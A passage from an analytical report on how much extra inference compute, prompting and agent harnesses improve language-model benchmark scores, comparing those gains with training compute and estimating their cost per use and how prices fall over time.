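| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. Gains on it and on FrontierMath varied widely between models, so the average is a poor guide to any one model's gain.

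The last column roughly estimates the gain per tenfold increase in the budget. TerminalBench's 1.3-point gain is much smaller than FrontierMath's, but its budget grew by only 37%, so the two benchmarks' gains per tenfold increase are fairly close. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench.

The two cybersecurity tests had even larger budgets. One was a set of 71 challenges in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network and allowed 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at that limit, while the oldest had levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one.

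Performance can plateau even when extra tokens could still help. On FrontierMath, 94% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 6% used up the budget. A harness that pushed the model towards a new approach might have made better use of the remaining tokens.

### Credit for any correct submission

As on HealthBench, each attempt on the other four main benchmarks was scored by its best submission, so it succeeded if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it. These scores therefore measure coverage within an attempt, and a user who received only the final answer could do worse. Counting only the first or only the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting only the last made no difference because models that found a correct repair kept it.

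Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions raised the success rate above that of the first submission by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically significant benefit from feedback, although on TerminalBench models reached 90% of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

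How realistic the feedback is depends on the task. A programmer can often run tests, but someone asking an expert-level question usually has no answer to check against. For Humanity's Last Exam, the gains without feedback are therefore a better guide to ordinary use, though even those include credit for correct answers that the model later abandoned.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked how best to spend a fixed number of tokens. A serial approach gives them all to one long attempt, in which the model can build on what it has learned. A parallel approach divides them among independent attempts, which can escape an early mistake but have less time each. At the largest budget, the average success rates were:

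| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The right-hand column again shows coverage, so its figures apply only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Ten short attempts overtook one long one at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, they did so only near the largest budget. Those tasks require models to write code and use tools, and an attempt that runs out of tokens halfway through produces little usable work.

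Grading errors could exaggerate the first two gains, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. If the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, as in the coverage formula. On Humanity's Last Exam, two stronger models rechecked the grading and found one false positive among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false positives would inflate the score for ten attempts by about 0.5 points, far less than the 18.9-point gain.

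The HealthBench result is more doubtful, and some of the 28-point gain is probably noise. GPT-4o-mini's scores there often differed considerably from those of the stronger judges. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the scores were too high about as often as they were too low. That would be true of an average, but this measure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes. A single score that is too high can therefore make a task count as solved, even if other attempts are scored too low.

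### What newer models do with a large budget

Newer models tended to benefit less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. But once they had begun to solve tasks, newer models generally gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens per attempt. This pattern was clearest on the cybersecurity challenges and also appeared on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no sign of it on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench.

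A test with a small budget can therefore understate how much models have improved. How much a larger budget helps also depends partly on training. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, so more tokens would not have improved their results as much. Some of the difference in slope may only reflect where each model is on its S-curve, since a model that can barely do any of the tasks will have a flat curve.

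McFadyen and colleagues split the newer models' advantage into three parts to find out where it came from. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for a task within its reach, and reliability is how often it succeeds on such a task.

Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability increased on all except HealthBench. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. By these estimates, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for a cybersecurity challenge of average difficulty, but about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. The newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks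 and solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens on the same tasks.

Reach and reliability are hard to separate because both depend on p. A model with p = 0.02 on some task has less than a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten attempts, so the analysis would almost certainly put the task beyond its reach. If a newer model then solves the task half the time, it appears to be newly within reach, even though the older model would have had an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

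## Estimates of the training compute the gains replace

Most of the experiments so far report gains in percentage points, which don't compare well across benchmarks. Gaining ten points on FrontierMath is quite different from gaining ten points on a trivia quiz. Davidson and colleagues tried to express such gains in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. This is still the most direct attempt to compare elicitation with training, but its numbers are easy to misread.

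### Converting a score into training compute

Start with a model trained with compute C, and measure its score with the technique. Then find C′, the training compute at which a model of the same family would reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

gain = C′ / C

Ideally, developers would have trained both models compute-optimally, meaning with the mix of model size and training data that gives the best result for a given amount of compute.

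On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM 62B more than about nine times as much training compute would have. PaLM 62B scored 29.9% with a chain of thought, while PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without one. Google trained both models on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to model size, and the larger model used about nine times as much (540/62).

This is a coarse lower bound. PaLM came in only three sizes, so comparing two of them can only give a ratio of about 8, 9 or 67. The estimate of 9 therefore partly reflects which sizes Google happened to train.

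To get a point estimate, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Then

gain ≈ r^(Δ/D)

where r is the ratio of training compute between two unaided models, D is the difference between their scores, and Δ is the number of points the technique adds. In one of their examples, 200 times as much compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training a verifier raised it by 8. The gain is therefore about 200^(8/20), or 8.

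For PaLM 62B on GSM8K, the prompt adds 20.3 points and the larger model adds 8.3, so the same formula gives 8.7^(20.3/8.3), or about 200. The data therefore support both "more than 9" and "about 200", but the second figure depends on the straight line continuing far beyond the largest PaLM.

### The survey's estimates

The survey covers more than a dozen techniques. In this selection, the one-time cost is the compute for fine-tuning as a share of pretraining:

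| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per use | Changes weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times | no |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times | no |
| LATS agent | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times | no |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged | yes, trained to use tools |
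| Verification | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times | yes, a trained verifier |

The number 26 appears twice because both comparisons are between one of the smaller GPT-3 models and the largest. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests. On two other benchmarks, few-shot prompting helped only about as much as doubling the training compute, so the table shows the technique's most favorable results.

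LATS has a model explore a branching tree of possible actions and reflect on its failures. GPT-3.5 using LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of either model, so the figure of a 10-fold gain in training compute relies on outside estimates. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a straight-line fit puts the gain from LATS at about 400-fold. Davidson and colleagues call that figure very uncertain because they fitted the line to only two data points.

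Toolformer also compares across model families, because it builds on GPT-J and uses GPT-3 as the baseline. The model gained nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

### What a gain of 9 is worth in months

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a gain corresponds to

months of scaling = 12 × log(gain) / log(g)

Bengio and colleagues put g, the factor by which training compute for the largest models grows each year, at about 5. At that rate, a gain equivalent to 9 times the training compute equals 12 × log 9 / log 5, or about 16 months of growth.

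The estimate that chain-of-thought prompting put AI 16 months ahead applies only to particular benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Sixteen months of scaling would have improved the models at many other things, including tasks where Sprague and colleagues found that a chain of thought hardly helps. The gain also happens only once. Users can add the prompt to the next model too, but it won't put that model another 16 months ahead.

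A third problem is that AI companies don't stand still on everything except compute for 16 months. They also find better algorithms and training data, which let them reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers combine the two trends into "effective compute", the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Because effective compute grows faster than raw compute, the same gain of 9 is worth less time:

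| Assumed growth | Factor per year | A gain of 9 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 5 | 16 months |
| Effective compute, low estimate | 15 | 10 months |
| Effective compute, high estimate | 50 | 7 months |

The factor of 15 comes from a footnote in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The factor of 50 is the fivefold growth in compute multiplied by a tenfold yearly gain from software, which is Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI. His 80% interval for the software gain runs from 2 to 50, so the gain of 9 could be worth 5 to 11 months.

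### Software progress is mostly about training

A gain of 9 is close to Ho's figure for a whole year of software progress, but the two measure different things and aren't directly comparable. Ho mainly estimates how much less compute developers need to train a model of a given ability.

One way to estimate gains in training efficiency is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to the results. With few models, the estimate can be far off. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The other common approach is to fit a statistical model to ability, compute and release date, typically assuming that every company's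 software is equally good at any given time.

Central estimates of the yearly improvement differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three sources that put it at roughly 3 or 4 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests it might be 60 times, based on a weighted average over several levels of ability.

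Some of that larger number may come from elicitation. In the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. One reply conceded that inference compute might be substituting for training compute. A model that writes ten times as much before answering can match a larger model's score, and a method that counts only training compute will count the gain from the extra writing as more efficient training.

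According to Ho, the existing estimates also don't fully capture improvements in post-training, because companies publish little about the compute it takes. He thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and much of the rest from a few algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. In one experiment he describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

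Better training data can't help a model that has finished training. We would therefore learn very little from a tenfold yearly software gain about how much a fixed set of weights could still improve.

### Weak points in the method

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced the techniques rather than running experiments. The researchers behind those papers had some reason to pick benchmarks on which their techniques did well. When there were several comparisons between models on a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues normally used the one with the highest gain. That is reasonable for a lower bound, but it favours the model size at which a technique works best.

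Controlled experiments are possible for some kinds of software progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* built a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss without a given algorithmic improvement. Models that small don't benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, so the same experiment for that technique would require several large training runs.

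The gain also changes with scale. On GSM8K, a chain of thought slightly lowered the score of PaLM 8B, which makes its gain less than 1. This variation makes the definition ambiguous, because the gain could be either how much more compute an unaided model would need to match an aided one, or how much less an aided model needs to match an unaided one. The first definition gives about 200 for the model with 62 billion parameters. The second gives about 23 for the 540B model, since by interpolation a PaLM of about 24 billion parameters with a chain of thought would match the unaided 540B model. The two definitions would give the same figure if the gain were the same at every scale.

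A large gain can mean only that more training barely helps on the benchmark, which makes the denominator D in the straight-line formula tiny. When D is negative, the result is meaningless. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion. The formula therefore gives chain-of-thought prompting a gain of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute, even though the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

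For some tasks, C′ doesn't exist, because a bare model can't open a web page or run a program however much compute goes into its training. The unit works worst for agent harnesses, which are now the most important technique. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many harnesses and suggested comparing one harness with another instead.

The size of the gain from combining techniques is also unclear. Multiplying the table's figures for few-shot prompting, chain of thought and verification gives about 6,000, equivalent to more than five years of scaling. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is much smaller. PaLM's GSM8K scores partly support this, since worked examples added far less when combined with majority voting, but the survey has too little data to settle the question. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, adding a majority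 vote raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

The most damaging evidence is in the survey's own appendix. PaLM's larger models had seen too little data for their size. With more data the 540B model would probably have scored higher unaided, and the prompt would have looked less valuable beside it. So Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic's 52-billion and 175-billion-parameter models from 2023, which they expected to be better trained. Leaving out AQuA, the gains looked like this:

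| Benchmark | Gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| ARC, easy questions | 1.4 |
| ARC, challenge questions | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 |

At fivefold growth, these gains are equivalent to one to five months of scaling. Better-trained models only partly explain this, because these benchmarks also involve less mathematics than GSM8K. I still think the appendix is a better guide than the headline figure to how much training compute the prompt replaced on an ordinary test in 2023.

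### Estimates for models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for a prompt or a harness on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest published figure is for longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models. The curve implies that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

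The figure for o1 mixes elicitation with training, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) allows a rough separation, since users can turn its "extended thinking" on or off without changing the weights. Epoch AI estimated that its total gain over the previous Claude was equivalent to around 10 times the training compute, with a range of 1 to 100. It attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking. Because gains multiply, each half is √10, or roughly 3 times the training compute.

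Extended thinking gave a gain equivalent to tripling training compute, or about eight months of scaling, but it also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Separating this gain from the effect of reasoning training assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Even if that is right, the model had already been trained to use the extra thinking, so the factor of 3 is a poor guide to the gain that longer outputs would give a model without such training.

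A lower bound for harnesses can be worked out from two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite a harness for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. On 100 LawBench cases in which the model must predict the criminal charges, gpt-oss-20b in the new harness beat gpt-oss-120b in a plain one by 16 points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train, almost ten times as much as the smaller one. By the survey's method, the harness was therefore worth more than a nearly tenfold increase in training compute.

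That is for one attempt per case. When each system had 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60 cases at least once and the smaller one 56. Applying the straight-line formula to both results shows how much the number of attempts matters:

| Attempts per case | Points added by the new harness | Points added by the larger model | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 9.1 | about 580 |
| 64 | 3 | 7 | about 2.7 |

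Neither gain should be taken literally, and the second rests on a difference of three cases. But the contrast makes sense, because most of the harness's 25 points came from cases that gpt-oss-20b could already solve occasionally in the plain harness. With the new harness, the model solved those cases much more often, but few new cases became solvable. The new harness therefore replaced a lot of training for a user who gets one answer, but very little for someone who can check 64.

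The result doesn't carry over well to other tasks. On a test of predicting chemical reactants, the larger model stayed ahead even with one attempt. Kim and colleagues also applied the harness, unchanged, to three new classification tasks. It had a small advantage on two of them with one attempt, but the advantage disappeared with a second. The harness selected its prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels, and on one banking task this made it allow several answers to a question that required exactly one.

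Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HotpotQA with two Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their results can't give a clean compute ratio, because Alibaba trained its small models partly on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Counting only the small model's own training would leave out compute that helped produce it.

The comparison shows where a harness could stand in for a larger model. Over all 300 questions, the 8B model in either of two optimised harnesses beat the 32B model on a single attempt, but it didn't on the questions labelled hard. One search produced 40 harnesses, and with every one of them the 8B model trailed on the hard questions, however many attempts it had. Kim and colleagues then optimised a harness specifically for hard questions. With that harness, the 8B model nearly matched the 32B model on a single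 attempt (59.3% against 59.5%), but over 128 attempts it solved only 73% of the hard questions, while the 32B model solved 78%.

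## What the gains cost each time the model is used

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over every later use of the model, but a longer chain of thought or a hundred extra attempts adds to the cost of each request that uses them. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't include this cost per request. If people use a model enough, a technique that needs no training can cost more in total than the larger training run that would have given the same improvement.

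### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer needs a certain score on a set of tasks and can reach it in two ways. One is to train a model at cost T and have it write a chain of thought, which makes each answer 10 times as expensive. The other is to train a model with 9 times as much compute and have it answer directly. The 9 and the 10 are Davidson and colleagues' figures for chain-of-thought prompting. Let I be what the developer would spend on direct answers from the smaller model over its lifetime. The total costs are

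smaller model with a chain of thought = T + 10 × I

larger model = 9 × T + m × I

where m is the cost of a direct answer from the larger model divided by the cost of one from the smaller model. The two totals are equal when

I = 8 × T / (10 − m)

The value of m depends on how the developer uses the extra training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, while the cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters alone. If parameters and training data grow at the same rate, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, a rule of thumb that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also uses. With 9 times the compute, each answer then costs 3 times as much. If all the extra compute goes into parameters, as it did between the two larger PaLM models,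 each answer costs 9 times as much.

| What grows with 9 times the training compute | m | The larger model is cheaper once I passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data, 3 times each | 3 | 1.1 × T |
| Parameters only, 9 times | 9 | 8 × T |

For a $500 million training run, the thresholds are about $570 million and $4 billion of spending on direct answers.

Some recent models fall outside this range. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differ about 9-fold in training compute, but each model uses only some of its weights on any given token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an analysis written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of weights used per token at 5.1 billion for the larger model and 3.6 billion for the smaller. If we count only arithmetic operations, m is about 1.4 and the threshold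 falls to 0.9 × T. The real threshold is probably higher, because the larger model also needs more memory.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The two systems perform equally well. On grade-school mathematics, PaLM 62B with a chain of thought actually beat PaLM 540B without one, so 9 understates the gain there. On many ordinary benchmarks, a chain of thought was worth less than a doubling of training compute.
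- Every request uses the chain of thought. A developer who saved it for hard questions would pay less.
- The chain makes answers 10 times as expensive. Davidson and colleagues give this as an upper figure, based on the lengths of the worked examples in the original prompts. If the multiple were 5, the threshold with m = 3 would rise to 4 × T, and with m = 9 the smaller model would be cheaper at any volume.
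- Compute costs the same for training and inference, and its price stays constant.
- Neither model exists yet. If the developer has already trained the smaller one, T is no longer part of the decision, and the thresholds rise to 1.3 × T and 9 × T.

The answer also depends on who is paying. A research team that runs someone else's model a few thousand times will never come near these thresholds, so the technique is the obvious choice. A company that serves millions of customers might pass them. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* reports that by October 2025, major AI companies were starting to use more compute to serve their models than to train them. That doesn't prove they had passed the threshold, because I includes only the cost of direct answers, and much of the compute used to serve models already went into long reasoning.

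Newer models give a similar exchange rate. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, models trained with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts give a factor of 14. If the number of parameters follows the square-root rule, the smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token, so it needs roughly 4.6 times as much compute to reach the same score. The corresponding ratio in the chain-of-thought example with m = 3 is 10/3, or 3.3.

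This comparison is rough because it averages the best ten results in each band of training compute, and models in different bands also differ in other ways. It also holds only over a limited range, because scores in Ruiloba Portilla's data eventually stopped rising, as they did in the experiments with larger token budgets. Past that point, more inference cannot make up for the smaller training run.

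### How much of the reasoning gain costs extra

A reasoning model can beat its predecessor by making better use of each token or by writing more of them, and the buyer pays for the extra tokens with every answer. Epoch AI attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking turned off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer output.

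Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and fitted a straight line. He then used the line to estimate the model's score at its predecessor's output length. The difference between this estimate and the predecessor's actual score is the boost at fixed length, and any further gain along the line comes from longer reasoning.

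| Benchmark | Boost at fixed length | Boost from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH required chains of thought up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the cost. The estimate that longer reasoning accounts for 92% of the gain is probably too high, because it assumes scores rise in a straight line, and they can't go above 100%. When Ord used curves that flatten out, longer reasoning still contributed much more than the boost at fixed length.

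These percentages show how much of the gain a buyer has to pay for on each use, but they don't mean that 82% of it was available without training. Ord measured the benefit of length only on the trained model, and he says that training taught the model to use longer chains productively. The untrained predecessor might have gained very little from writing 30 times as much. If we then counted the effect of longer answers before the effect of training, we would attribute most of the gain to training. The same problem arose in dividing PaLM's gain between prompt and size.

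Ord also assumes, as Epoch AI does, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from its predecessor only in its reasoning training, but Anthropic may have improved other things. He argues that other improvements would only strengthen his conclusion, since they would inflate the boost measured at a fixed reasoning length. That is right if they raise scores equally at every length. But if a better base model also makes long reasoning more useful, some of the boost he attributes to length comes from the base model.

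Ord acknowledges that the confounding is worse for later generations, because public models differ in their pretraining data, size and much else, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of more reasoning training. His figures therefore apply to one model, released in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning in the next version, Claude Sonnet 4, so at least some of that extra cost was temporary.

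### Cost relative to a human's

A rising bill can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore argues for comparing spending with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a job that would cost $100 by hand, and next year's agent spends $40 on a job that would cost $800. The bill is eight times larger but still 5% of the human cost, so the increase doesn't make AI less competitive. If the newer agent spent $400 on the $800 job, the fraction would rise from 5% to 50%. Gains that raise the fraction this much can't be repeated many times before a person is cheaper.

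Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. It thinks the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, relying partly on much more compute relative to human cost. The argument clarifies what to measure, but its charts use invented data, so it gives no evidence of how the fraction actually changed.

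Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a chart from METR to compare the hourly costs of AI agents and human engineers. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task at a given horizon by the horizon to get an hourly rate. The human engineers' lowest rate was about $120, while the agents' lowest rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

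The agents became much more expensive near the limit of what they could do:

| Model | Cheaper point | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, this works out at about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour one, so with the same weights, a task less than three times as long cost nearly 25 times as much. The agent fails half of these tasks, so a user who can recognise a failure and try again would pay about twice as much for each success.

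These rates may be too high for OpenAI's models. METR estimated their prices from an older model, and Ord wouldn't be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. Across the models on the chart, longer horizons were weakly correlated with higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising, which is the opposite of what Redwood Research suspects. The chart has too few models, and their prices are too uncertain, to settle which is right. A clearer test would be whether the cost of a task at the limit of a new model's ability doubles faster than the length of that task. If it does, AI labour at the frontier is getting more expensive relative to human labour.

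### Prices at a fixed level of performance

The break-even calculation assumed constant prices, and they have not been constant. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost of a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest posted price at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × (performance) + b₂ × (time in years)

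where performance is log(s / (1 − s)) for a score s between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the cost of reaching the same score falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) each year. For models that offered the best available score at their price, that factor was 5.3 on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the margin of error runs from 0.7 to 32, so the true price could even have risen.

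Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as a given level of performance gets cheaper, because each new record can take much more inference. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

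Part of the progress on GPQA Diamond came from this extra spending. Among models with the best score at their price, performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Holding the cost fixed made no difference on GPQA Diamond in a separate sample of record-holding models, but that sample had only seven.

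Other estimates of the fall in prices vary widely. In February 2026, Epoch AI put it very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold over the eight months, or about 5-fold a year. By September 2026, Epoch AI was reporting a 13-fold yearly fall.

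*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the slowest fall in prices. It builds a price index, like those that statistical agencies use for computers, by relating 21,024 posted prices to a measure of each model's capability. The price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but didn't fall in the last six months.

| Source | What it prices | Yearly fall |
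|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token, adjusted for capability, averaged over the models on sale | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score, from the models with the best value | about 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completing tasks at a given level | 13 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A given score on a combined index of benchmarks | 73 times (median) |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each source holds fixed. Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while the others track the lowest price for reaching a given level of performance, which a single efficient new model can reduce suddenly. A price per token also ignores changes in how many tokens a model writes. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But the token counts all came from one measurement in mid-2026, so this result can't rule out the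 faster estimates. Ruiloba Portilla's figure is unstable, since a different way of averaging gives 32,000 instead of 73, or 27 if one outlying level is left out.

If prices do fall this fast, long reasoning won't stay expensive. Epoch AI imagines a system that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If prices fell 10-fold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell 5-fold each year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, because very small models may lack general ability however well developers train them. It also cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of cheap models trained to imitate larger ones.

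However, cheaper tokens don't change the relative cost of a technique. A chain of thought that makes an answer ten times as expensive still does so after prices fall, and the break-even thresholds don't change if training and inference compute get cheaper by the same proportion.

The price of using a model with fixed weights has fallen more slowly than overall AI price trends suggest. Zhu tracked the posted prices of individual models and found that they fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, so a customer who kept using the same weights would have missed most of it. Posted prices may understate the fall in sellers' costs, since a company can cut its costs without passing on the savings. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware for a given amount of computing gets about 30% cheaper each year,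 and better serving software also lowers costs. But many of the savings on Epoch AI's list, such as smaller models that imitate larger ones and models that reason more concisely, require training. If training runs stopped, prices would probably keep falling, but more slowly.

### When a better harness costs less

Some harness changes raise the score while using less computation, as OpenAI's two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and the Provider Adapter did for GPT-6 Astra. When the cost multiple is below 1, no break-even calculation is needed because the higher-scoring harness is cheaper from the first use.

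This can happen because an agent that keeps losing its place pays for the same work again and again. The cost of a wasted step is also larger than it seems. Because the whole history goes back to the model each time, a task that adds d tokens per step makes the model process

d × (1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens over n steps. With 2,000 tokens per step, a 50-step task comes to 2.55 million tokens. If a better search command lets the agent finish in 25 steps, the total is 650,000, about a quarter as much for half the steps. Compaction saves tokens in the same way. Replacing the history with a 2,000-token summary halfway through the 50 steps would bring the total down to about 1.35 million, plus the cost of writing the summary.

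Real savings are smaller because companies charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, around a tenth of the normal price according to Gundlach and colleagues. They still found that rereading this text made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified.

A harness that removes wasted steps can improve scores and cost less, but one that adds attempts, checks or judges usually uses more tokens to raise scores. Token use can also vary greatly between harnesses with similar scores, so switching harnesses may save a user money.

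### Who can afford large budgets

Whether an expensive technique is worthwhile depends on the value of an extra success. Land's system solved 20 percentage points more of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about $37 more per puzzle. Each additional solution therefore cost about $185, the extra spending on five puzzles. That is too much for help with a routine email, but a small expense for a company with an urgent software fault.

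Researchers outside the large companies already struggle to pay for testing models at full strength. Gundlach and colleagues report that running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars, and that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on the original ARC-AGI benchmark. They warn that if the cost of frontier performance keeps rising, access to it may become concentrated among users with large budgets.

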